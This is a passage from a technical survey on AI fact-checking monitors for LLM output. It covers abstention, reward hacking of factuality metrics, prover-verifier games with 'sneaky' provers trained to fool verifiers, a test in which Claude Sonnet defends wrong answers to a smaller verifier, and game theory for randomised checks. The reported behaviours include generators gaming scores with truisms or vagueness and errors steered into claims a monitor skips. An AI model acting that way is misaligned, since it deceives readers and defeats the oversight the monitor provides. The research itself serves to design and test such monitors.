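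These percentages are out of date because the models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) are more than six years old. The researchers also collected 1,000 cases for each of three outcomes (all models still giving a verdict, all reporting a gap, and the models disagreeing), so the sample does not show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. But small qualifiers still matter in medical evidence. If a source states that X "does not usually interact with other drugs", dropping "usually" makes it support a much stronger claim. A system that summarises each page before judging the claim, as ClaimCheck does, could drop that word from the summary.

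Training on examples with deleted evidence raised the models' F1 by up to 17.8 points at recognising insufficient evidence and by up to 2.6 points at ordinary fact-checking. The benefit of such training depends on what the examples of insufficient evidence look like. Qiu and colleagues trained copies of DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on scientific claims, creating the "not enough information" examples in a different way for each copy. They then tested each copy on 54 hard cases, confirmed by human annotators, in which the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it.

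| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| A fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| Sentences from a cited document that do not settle the claim | 68% |
| Passages that share many words with the claim but do not settle it | 69% |

The copy trained on the fixed marker recognised that marker perfectly. On the hard cases, it gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3% and mostly called the claims supported. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, handled the hard cases well without any special training, but failed in the same way after training on the fixed marker. Fine-tuning a small monitor on poorly made examples can therefore destroy an ability it already had.

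For the claim about interactions, a search that returns nothing is easier to judge than a page reporting that X did not interact with one painkiller. The page looks like support for the claim because it mentions X, drugs and the absence of an interaction, but it covers only that painkiller.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar problem in a newer 9-billion-parameter model. Of 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it judged 49 correctly when it could search only a small collection of passages, but 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. It called 48 of the other 51 supported or refuted. On the 128 claims with a definite answer, it was right 101 times in each condition, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from claims it should have left undecided.

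The drop is partly because abstaining was easy with the small collection, which contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims. With all of Wikipedia available, the model found related pages and read too much into them. Some of its definite verdicts may have been right, because Wikipedia may contain evidence the annotators did not mark, but this probably does not explain most of the drop.

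Asking the model directly whether it had enough evidence did not solve the problem. In one version of the system, the model answered that question after a search and could request up to two more searches. This more than doubled the number of model calls. With the full collections, accuracy changed by between −2 and +3 points, no more than it varied between repeated runs. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a study by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or made mistakes even with sufficient evidence, while large models tended to answer even when the evidence was insufficient.

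### When a search finds nothing

Misinformation often spreads before anyone has published evidence against it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) compares automatic systems with professional fact-checkers and concludes that, for most claims, the systems could not refute misinformation the way professionals do. Under its criteria, realistic test evidence must be sufficient to refute the claim and must not come from an article that has already fact-checked it. None of the datasets it surveys meets both criteria.

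Leaked fact-checks matter even more for a monitor that runs during generation. If the generator has just invented a clinical trial, nobody has written an article debunking it, so a system that learned to look for other people's verdicts will find none. The monitor has to draw its own conclusion when a search for the trial returns nothing.

What an empty search means depends on the claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false before the search, and *s* the chance that the search finds the trial or interaction if it exists. If the claim is that a trial exists, finding nothing makes the probability that the claim is false

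$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

If the claim is that there are no interactions, finding nothing makes it

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

The ranking example gave the trial claim a 30% chance of being false and the interaction claim a 20% chance. Suppose a search finds a real trial 90% of the time but a real interaction only 20% of the time. An empty result raises the chance that the trial is invented from 30% to 81%, but it lowers the chance that the interaction claim is false only from 20% to 17%. A monitor would approve invented trials if it treated every empty search as support, and would reject many true statements about safety if it treated them all as refutation.

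If the monitor instead searches a database that contains 90% of known interactions and still finds nothing, the chance that the interaction claim is false drops to 2.4%. Because the claim covers only known interactions, a complete list of recorded interactions would settle it, even though the list could not prove that no interaction exists. The monitor therefore needs to record what it found, where it searched, and how complete that source is.

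### What to do with undecided claims

Existing systems use opposite defaults. The equation checker built by Elimelech and colleagues lets equations it cannot evaluate pass, while Obeso and colleagues count entities with insufficient information as hallucinated. Suppose the monitor cannot decide ten claims, of which two are false:

| Policy | False claims that get through | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
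| Let all ten pass | 2 | 0 |
| Flag all ten | 0 | 8 |
| Send all ten to a slower checker | 0.2 on average | 0.4 on average |

The last row assumes that the slower checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. It gives the best result, but it takes ten slow checks.

Without a slower checker, the better default depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a false claim does harm *h* when it gets through, and flagging a true claim does harm *d*, letting all ten pass costs 2*h* and flagging them all costs 8*d*. Flagging is better if a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. For a single claim with probability *p* of being false, the monitor should flag it if

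$$p\,h > (1-p)\,d.$$

After the weak search, the interaction claim has a one-in-six chance of being false. With the earlier harm value of 60, letting it pass does 10 units of harm on average. A warning that worries the reader does 20 units of harm if the claim is true, or 16.7 on average, so the monitor should not issue one. But a short note such as "not confirmed" might do only 5 units of harm if the claim is true, or 4.2 on average, so adding it is better than leaving the claim unmarked, provided readers notice it. For the invented trial, even the stronger warning is worthwhile. The default should therefore depend on the claim and on how the flag changes the text.

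A system can also make claims undecided by applying strict rules after the model has reached a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues used four such rules:

- At least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- To call a claim supported, the model must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting", and a "conflicting" verdict needs passages on both sides.
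- If the claim reports what someone said, a second model call must confirm the speaker, the statement and the time.

Verdicts that broke a rule were changed to "not enough information", which happened to 24 of 293. Ten of them had been right, five changed from wrong to right, and nine were wrong before and after. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. The rule about reported statements caused most of the new errors, overturning ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. It applied to one claim about revenue going to "states" because the program parsed that word as a verb. The rule about conflicting passages caused no new errors, since all five verdicts it overturned had been wrong.

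Whether the evidence settles a claim also depends on the model's standard of proof. In the 15 cases where it abstained despite having the full evidence, it often required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not accept a passage calling a film science fiction as proof that the film was not horror, which is defensible because a film can be both. In other cases it did not do the arithmetic needed to check a percentage. A model this strict might also decide that "once a day" on X's label does not rule out a usual dose of twice a day.

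Choosing a larger model does not reliably fix this. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages, the models left undecided between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer. The 9-billion-parameter model left the fewest undecided, while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family left 28. However, the researchers did not check whether the passages contained all the necessary evidence.

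### What a small verifier can do

ClaimCheck, the small-model system by Putta and colleagues, scored 76.4% on 500 claims from AVeriTeC. Of these claims, 61.0% are refuted, 24.4% are supported, 7.6% have conflicting evidence and 7.0% lack enough evidence. Calling every claim refuted would therefore score 61.0%. A system that judged every supported and refuted claim correctly but never left a claim undecided would score 85.4%.

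The overall score is thus a poor measure of how well a small model recognises undecided claims. Some systems are not designed to recognise them. For example, the final version of Papelo, which competed in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, was instructed never to answer "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a later contest scored above 0.1 on either label.

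Still, ClaimCheck's result shows that a small model can be useful when the evidence is available. Putta and colleagues restricted searches to pages published before each claim, to keep out later fact-checks. GPT-4o with its own web search scored 74.6% without that restriction. ClaimCheck's accuracy also depended on the model reasoning before it answered. On a sample of 100 claims, accuracy was 75% with reasoning at every stage and 54% with none. It was 65% with reasoning turned off only for the final verdict, and 66% with it turned off only for page summaries. A monitor that skips reasoning to keep up with the generator may therefore lose much of its accuracy.

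Even smaller models can compare a sentence with a short text. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) used two models with about 2 billion parameters each to check answers against a company's staff handbook. A typical partly wrong answer gave the right opening hours but the wrong days. The pair reached an F1 of 0.81 at telling correct answers from partly wrong ones. Calling every answer correct would give 0.67. The test used only about 100 sets of questions and answers, and Cheung chose the cut-off that gave the best result on them, so performance on new questions would probably be lower. Checking a dose against a drug label is a task of this kind.

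### Why a stronger writer's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

This is probably because stronger writers make fewer surface errors, meaning errors a checker can notice without solving the problem. A weak model may contradict itself halfway through a solution, while a strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its wrong answer reads like a right one. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer as the writers became stronger. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a model did the labeling and other features of the text could also have changed.

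The checkers in this experiment had no outside evidence, so they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, this also led them to reject correct answers. In 39% of those wrong rejections, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. A monitor that has the drug's label does not need to work out the dose or look for a contradiction in the text, so it should be less affected by how well the generator writes, although this experiment did not test that.

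Most of these models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which also appears in tests of later models. In the grading test by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily when the writer was Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer.

The same models graded steps more reliably than they wrote them, as noted earlier. This is compatible with the finding above, because the grading result compares a model's checking with its own writing, while that finding compares the same checker across different writers. A model can be better at checking than at writing and still miss most of a strong writer's errors.

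The share of steps graded correctly can also be high when a checker misses most errors. Suppose 95% of a strong writer's steps are right, and a checker accepts 98% of the right steps and rejects 17% of the wrong ones. It grades 94% of all steps correctly but misses 83% of the errors.

Hard2Verify, the benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, probably also made checking easier by counting every step that follows from a mistake as wrong. A checker that found one error could often mark the later steps wrong without examining them closely. Finding the first error was harder. GPT-5's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong items, was 87% for grading steps and 71% for identifying the first wrong one. This shortcut wouldn't work for the medicine answer, because a wrong dose is no evidence that the statement about interactions is also false.

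Longer reasoning helped these checkers more than repeated quick judgements did. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 60 to 71 on a measure that penalises a checker for approving everything. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the same model made almost no difference. A monitor with a few seconds per claim may therefore do better to reason longer once than to make several quick judgements.

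### Checking proposed errors one by one

Another way to improve a weak checker is to give it a narrower question. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied how to filter solutions to difficult mathematics problems before human experts read them. Correct solutions to such problems are rare, so rejecting one is a serious loss. The researchers set a limit on the share of valid solutions the filter may reject, then tried to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

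Let *p* be the share of solutions that are valid, *F* the share of valid solutions the filter rejects and *T* the share of invalid solutions it rejects. For each valid solution that survives, the experts must read an average of

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-T)}{p(1-F)}$$

solutions. If one solution in ten is valid and nothing is filtered out, they read ten for each valid one. With *T* at 78% and *F* at 4%, they read about three.

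Their method, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from judging them:

1. A language model splits the solution into parts, and may split those parts again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text available.
2. A second call to the model receives one proposed error and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to make the solution invalid. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
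3. The solution's score is the highest number of "serious" votes that any single proposed error received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

Judging a specific proposed error seems easier than judging a whole solution. With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the AUC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. These figures are not fully comparable, because people labelled the solutions while a stronger language model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors.

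Nie and colleagues mainly compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. For one test, they used 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They set the thresholds on 100 other valid solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions of either kind.

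That zero exaggerates OSVerify's advantage over voting, though the advantage is still large. At least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set the threshold had received all 16 votes for rejection. To stay within the limit, the procedure put the threshold above 16, so voting could not reject anything. With a 10% limit, voting rejected 17 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47. When the researchers chose the best thresholds on the test solutions, with a 5% limit, the average rates were 38% for voting and 70% for OSVerify.

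Another weakness of the Putnam test is that a checker might have reacted partly to style, because the valid solutions were official ones from the competition's archive and language models wrote the invalid ones. In Hard2Verify, models wrote all the solutions. There, with gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 85% of invalid solutions and voting rejected 69%. With GPT-5 mini the rates were 86% and 83%, so the size of the benefit depends on the checker.

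While preparing that test, Nie and colleagues also re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that expert annotators had marked as fully correct. They found that five were invalid, including one that cited a nonexistent theorem. The annotators had worked carefully, spending more than 500 hours on the labels, but still missed some of the errors that strong writers make.

OSVerify is far too slow and expensive to run in full beside a generator. On Hard2Verify it used about 187,000 tokens per solution, which would cost roughly 14 cents at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, while the medicine answer cost 3 cents to write. But voting would not work as well with the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and a 5% limit, voting rejected 41% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86%.

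A monitor could still borrow the idea for the most important claims. "X has no known interactions" is hard to check because the monitor would have to look through every other drug. If a model proposes a specific counterexample, such as "X interacts with blood thinners", the monitor can search for that interaction, and a single page may refute the original claim. The method fails if the model never proposes the right drug, so finding no evidence of the proposed interactions would leave the claim undecided.

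## How errors move to claims the monitor does not check

After a monitor has worked through an answer, most of the remaining errors may be in claims it never checked. This could simply be chance. It could also be a result of training, if a generator that earned rewards for passing checks became more accurate only where the monitor looks. Or the generator could predict what the monitor will check and deliberately put false statements elsewhere. All three can leave the same errors in the same places, so telling them apart takes a comparison:

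| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The generator makes the same errors with and without a monitor |
| Training | The errors are in different places after training against the monitor, even once the monitor is switched off |
| Deliberate choice | The same model puts errors in different places when its instructions describe the checks differently |

### Errors left over by chance

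Suppose the monitor picks 12 of the medicine answer's 40 claims at random and catches 80% of the errors in them. On average, 2.8 of the answer's four errors (70%) are in unchecked claims. The monitor removes 0.96 errors from the claims it checks, which leaves 3.04 errors, 92% of them in unchecked claims. Someone who saw only finished answers could mistake this increase for evasion, even though the generator did nothing differently.

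Chance errors are also unevenly spread between checked and unchecked claims. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would rank low on a list sorted by uncertainty, and the false causal link would not be on the list at all. Claims about obscure subjects are probably both more likely to be wrong and harder to check, because the generator was trained on little text about those subjects and the monitor finds few pages to check against.

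### How a precision score rewards obvious facts

Training for factual text often uses precision as the score, meaning the share of claims with supporting evidence, as in FActScore. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Each repetition counts as another supported claim, and leaving out everything else does not lower the score.

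Researchers trained Mistral 7B to write texts made of obvious facts, or of one safe fact reworded repeatedly. The model's normal biographies scored 54% on FActScore, while those made of obvious facts scored 83%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82% with obvious facts.

Their remedy, Core, is a filter that runs after decomposition and before verification. It gives each claim *c* a weight for how informative it is:

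$$w(c) = -\ln P(c \mid H).$$

*H* is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". *P* is the probability that the claim is true given those statements, as estimated by a small language model. A claim that is certain to be true has a weight of 0, and one with a 1% chance has a weight of 4.6. Core then selects the claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no selected claim implies another and a minimum share of them follow from the original text. Core therefore reduces ten versions of "Biden is a human" to one, and drops that one too because *H* already implies it.

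The table gives precision for three kinds of text by Mistral 7B.

| Text | Biographies, FActScore | Same, with Core | Medical answers, SAFE | Same, with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |

In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, FActScore rated the corrupted biographies above the clean ones, but it never did so when used with Core.

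A monitor could use the same filter to avoid wasting checks on duplicates and truisms. But Core's weights measure surprise rather than harm, so a vague statement such as "X is safe for most people" would probably get a low weight even though a reader might rely on it. The filter also depends on how well its small models detect that one claim implies another.

Some automatic scores rise when the added text contains no facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source, using fixed phrases with no factual content, one of which was not a complete sentence. On four of the metrics, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries they replaced. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did.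 One of the four metrics was MiniCheck, which belongs to the same family as the verifier in Magomere and colleagues' experiments. A monitor that extracts claims first should be less vulnerable to this, because it would judge a false claim without the phrase beside it.

The metric that simply prompted GPT-4o-mini for a rating barely changed. But later research found that language models can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect checkers in training. One of those studies gave language-model judges responses with almost no content. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved 81% of them, GPT-4o approved 15% and o1 approved 6%.

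VeriScore has a related weakness, since it counts supported claims toward the score even when they are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed such claims in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every model that gave long answers.

### What training on these scores changed

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose one answer gives the dose as 50 mg twice a day and fails the monitor's check, while another says to take "the usual dose" and gives the monitor nothing to check. The vague answer scores higher, so training makes the model vaguer. This can happen without the model knowing that the monitor exists or intending to deceive it.

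Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu R.$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. *R*, which rewards relevance and general quality, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over a reference model's and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

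| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

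Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the answers got worse. Adding a reward for detail improved precision further but made the answers even worse, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance reward fixed most of this problem and lowered precision by 1.6 points, but a larger weight on detail brought the problem back.

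Answers did not get less detailed in this experiment, perhaps because the first part of the reward slightly favours longer ones. At 90% precision, it gives 0.82 for ten claims and 0.88 for forty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a stricter reward, which paid 1 if an answer had no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. They also wrote a checklist of key points for each question and scored how many an answer covered. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

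| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Key points | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Much of the gain from the strict reward may come from writing less. The original model's answers were fully supported 21.4% of the time. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be about 91%. Answers with 11.7 claims would then be fully supported 32% of the time, which accounts for about half of the rise to 41.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6 per answer and full support rose from 20.6% to 51.2%. The same calculation gives 50% from shortening alone. This estimate is rough because real claims are not independent,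 but Wang and colleagues also saw the share of supported claims change much less than the other measures during Qwen's training.

A shorter answer can mislead the reader through what it omits. If the answer about medicine X leaves out its interaction with blood thinners, every remaining claim may pass its check, but the reader may assume that X has no interactions.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can go wrong in a similar way. *KARL* (2026) explains how this happens when training compares a model's responses to the same question. If every response is either wrong or a refusal, and a refusal is rewarded more than a wrong answer, training always favours refusing. Such cases are common early in training, and the model can get stuck refusing before it learns to answer. Amatya and colleagues examined a released model, trained with KnowRL, that declined to answer most of a set of short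 factual questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 because the metric ignores refusals.

Other methods add their own safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) rewards detail and relevance, which it describes as a way to prevent overly short responses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) keeps an all-or-nothing reward but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

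The gains may be hard to reproduce. Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on one base model and, apart from two results on long answers, found no significant improvement over the untrained model. One of the five was Chen and colleagues' method, and even with the relevance reward, 36% of the biographies it produced contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. However, the reproduction in the original setup used only a tenth of the published training, so it doesn't show that the relevance reward fails at full scale.

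### Mistakes that training can exploit

How much a checker's mistakes distort training depends on whether the generator can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect of random mistakes with one number,

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

where ρ<sup>+</sup> is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and ρ<sup>−</sup> the share of right answers it rejects. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones has a *J* of 0.75, so in theory the model learns at about three-quarters of the normal speed. If *J* is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. The same formula can describe a kind of claim that the monitor always skips. All the false ones pass and no true one fails, so *J* is 0 and training provides no pressure towards accuracy. Unpredictable checks would keep *J* above 0.

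Checker mistakes that the generator can trigger at will are much more damaging. In one controlled experiment from the survey, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word and ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

In a more natural example, from medicine, a language model judged whether answers met the items on a checklist. The share of newly credited items that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training under a weak judge, but did not grow under a strong one. Most of the evidence is narrower. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

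A monitor that checks text as it appears will predictably miss errors in vague claims, which no single finding contradicts, and in implied claims, as in MontageLie. It will also miss errors in hard-to-source claims if it lets undecided ones pass, and in late claims if the checking budget has run out. Training against such a monitor could make these errors more common, but none of these experiments counted them before and after training. The experiments did measure a drift towards irrelevant facts, omissions and refusals.

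### Training the monitor against a deceptive writer

If training can teach a generator to exploit a monitor, a designer can use the same process to find the monitor's weaknesses and retrain it. A prover-verifier game does this with a strong prover that writes answers and a weaker verifier that judges them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced these games and found that verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

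Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to school mathematics problems with known answers, using models from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for convincing solutions that were wrong.

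The verifiers became more robust, in the sense that newly trained sneaky provers needed more training to fool them. Robustness also depended on the verifier's size. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Those with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and those as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds.

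The errors that still got through also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one small flaw. A retrained monitor may therefore let fewer errors through, but those errors may be harder to find. If it checks only some claims, it is also less likely to pick the one with the flaw. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, since their verifier read whole solutions.

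The paper also measured legibility, or how easily people can check a solution, by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. Training the prover only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. Over the rounds of the game, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which ended up as legible as the original model's. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

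Training for legibility lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In the paper's own smaller experiment, the figures were 22.3% and 57.0%. Kim and Lee avoided the loss by leaving the first model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form, which gave 56.9%. However, they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting also starts only after the first model has finished, so it would delay an answer that a monitor is supposed to check as it appears.

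*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can be coherent at every step and still omit one that only a strong model could fill in.

These results suggest retraining a monitor regularly on errors it missed, while keeping older examples in the training data. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining a judge on inputs it had wrongly approved cut its wrong approvals during training from an average of 655 per run to 42, and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without retraining. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly approved 9–31% of the time.

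Retraining also requires knowing which claims are false. That is easy for school mathematics and possible for a dose printed on a label, but much harder for a vague statement about safety. Retraining can only use errors that someone has found. If the extractor never lists implied claims, the verifier gets no examples of them, so people or a slower checker would have to examine some of the text that the monitor skipped.

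### What is known about deliberate choice

To hide an error deliberately, a generator must predict which claims the monitor will check and write differently because of that prediction. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows that a model can learn to write convincing errors. But it learned to because the researchers rewarded it for them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would do this without that reward.

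*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a test closer to the comparison needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1%. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. A difference this small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.31). Sonnet was also not told which claims Haiku would question, so the test does not show whether Sonnet could have moved its errors to claims that Haiku would not check.

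Haiku accepted honest mistakes at least as often as deliberate ones. When Sonnet was not instructed to deceive, its first answer to the same questions was wrong 47 times, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers unchanged (15%). On a harder set, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%). These rates are not directly comparable with those from the deception test, because honest mistakes cluster on difficult questions, where Haiku is also more likely to be wrong.

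## Random checks and checks chosen by an opponent

We can use game theory to work out how much harm a generator could do by putting errors where it predicts no checks, and which way of choosing checks would limit that harm.

### Two claims and one check

Suppose the medicine answer makes two claims, one about the dose and one about interactions, and the monitor can check one of them. The generator tries to get one false claim past the monitor. As in the ranking example, a false dose does 100 units of harm if it reaches the reader, and a false statement about interactions does 60. For now, assume that a check always finds an error and that a claim that fails its check does no harm. The generator has access to the harm values and the monitor's rule, including any probabilities in it, but not to the result of a random draw.

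| Monitor's rule | Claim the generator falsifies | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the interactions | Dose | 100 |
| Always check the dose | Interactions | 60 |
| Toss a fair coin | Dose | 50 |
| Check the dose 62.5% of the time | Either | 37.5 |

Any fixed choice fails completely, because the generator just falsifies the other claim. A coin toss is better, but it ignores the stakes. Each error has the same chance of getting through, so the generator picks the more harmful one. The monitor does best when both errors have the same expected harm. If it checks the dose with probability *q*, that means 100(1 − *q*) = 60*q*. For any two harms *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the best probability of checking the first claim is

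$$q=\frac{h_1}{h_1+h_2},$$

which leaves an expected harm of *h*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub>/(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>). A third claim, about the tablet's colour, would get no checks if an error there did only 5 units of harm, because the generator would still prefer to falsify one of the others.

The generator in this game loses nothing when it is caught, so it always tries to lie. Suppose instead that it loses *c* units when caught and gains as much from a successful lie as the reader loses. A false dose no longer has a positive expected gain once the monitor checks the dose with probability 100/(100 + *c*). For a false statement about interactions, the probability is 60/(60 + *c*). The two probabilities add up to 1 when *c* is √(100 × 60), or about 77.5. At that penalty or higher, a single check can deter both lies.

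### A listener who cannot punish

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) has no such penalty in its model. A speaker wants a listener to grant a request, whether or not it is justified. Whether it is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one. The listener commits in advance to a rule meant to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting both unjustified approvals and refusals.

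For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if they did well in both of their previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Every applicant will claim to have done well in both. If the employer picks which one to call at random, an applicant who did well in both jobs always gets hired, and one who did well in only one gets hired half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the probability of refusing the applicant who did well in both, plus the probabilities of hiring each of the two who did well in only one, is at least 1. Calling at random achieves this minimum, so no rule has a lower total. The total can't be lower because, whatever the employer does after hearing "both went well", they either turn away the applicant who did well in both or hire one who did well in only one.

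Their main theorem is that, with two facts and a finite number of possible cases, the listener never needs anything more complicated than a fair coin. The listener may flip it to choose which fact to check, or to choose between checking a fact and refusing. The listener also has no reason to abandon this rule after hearing the speaker.

Sometimes randomness doesn't help. Suppose a speaker's request depends on two facts, each a score between 0 and 1 with all scores equally likely, and is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. Checking one of the reported scores at random leads to a wrong decision a quarter of the time. Asking the speaker to show one score of at least two-thirds is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no rule does better. Randomness does help when there are three yes-or-no facts and at least two must be true. The best fixed rule gets two of the eight possible cases wrong.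 If the speaker names two true facts and the listener checks one of them at random, the average number of wrong cases falls to 1.5.

In the example with scores, letting the speaker choose what to show works because one high score is good evidence about the total. But if a monitor asked the generator for its best source, one good source for the dose would reveal little about the other 39 claims.

### When one check is enough

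Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, get a much stronger result for a sender with a different goal. Their sender wants to make as good an impression as possible, rather than to get a yes or no. The receiver wants to learn the whole report and can verify one part of it exactly. If the receiver catches a lie, it can assume the worst about everything.

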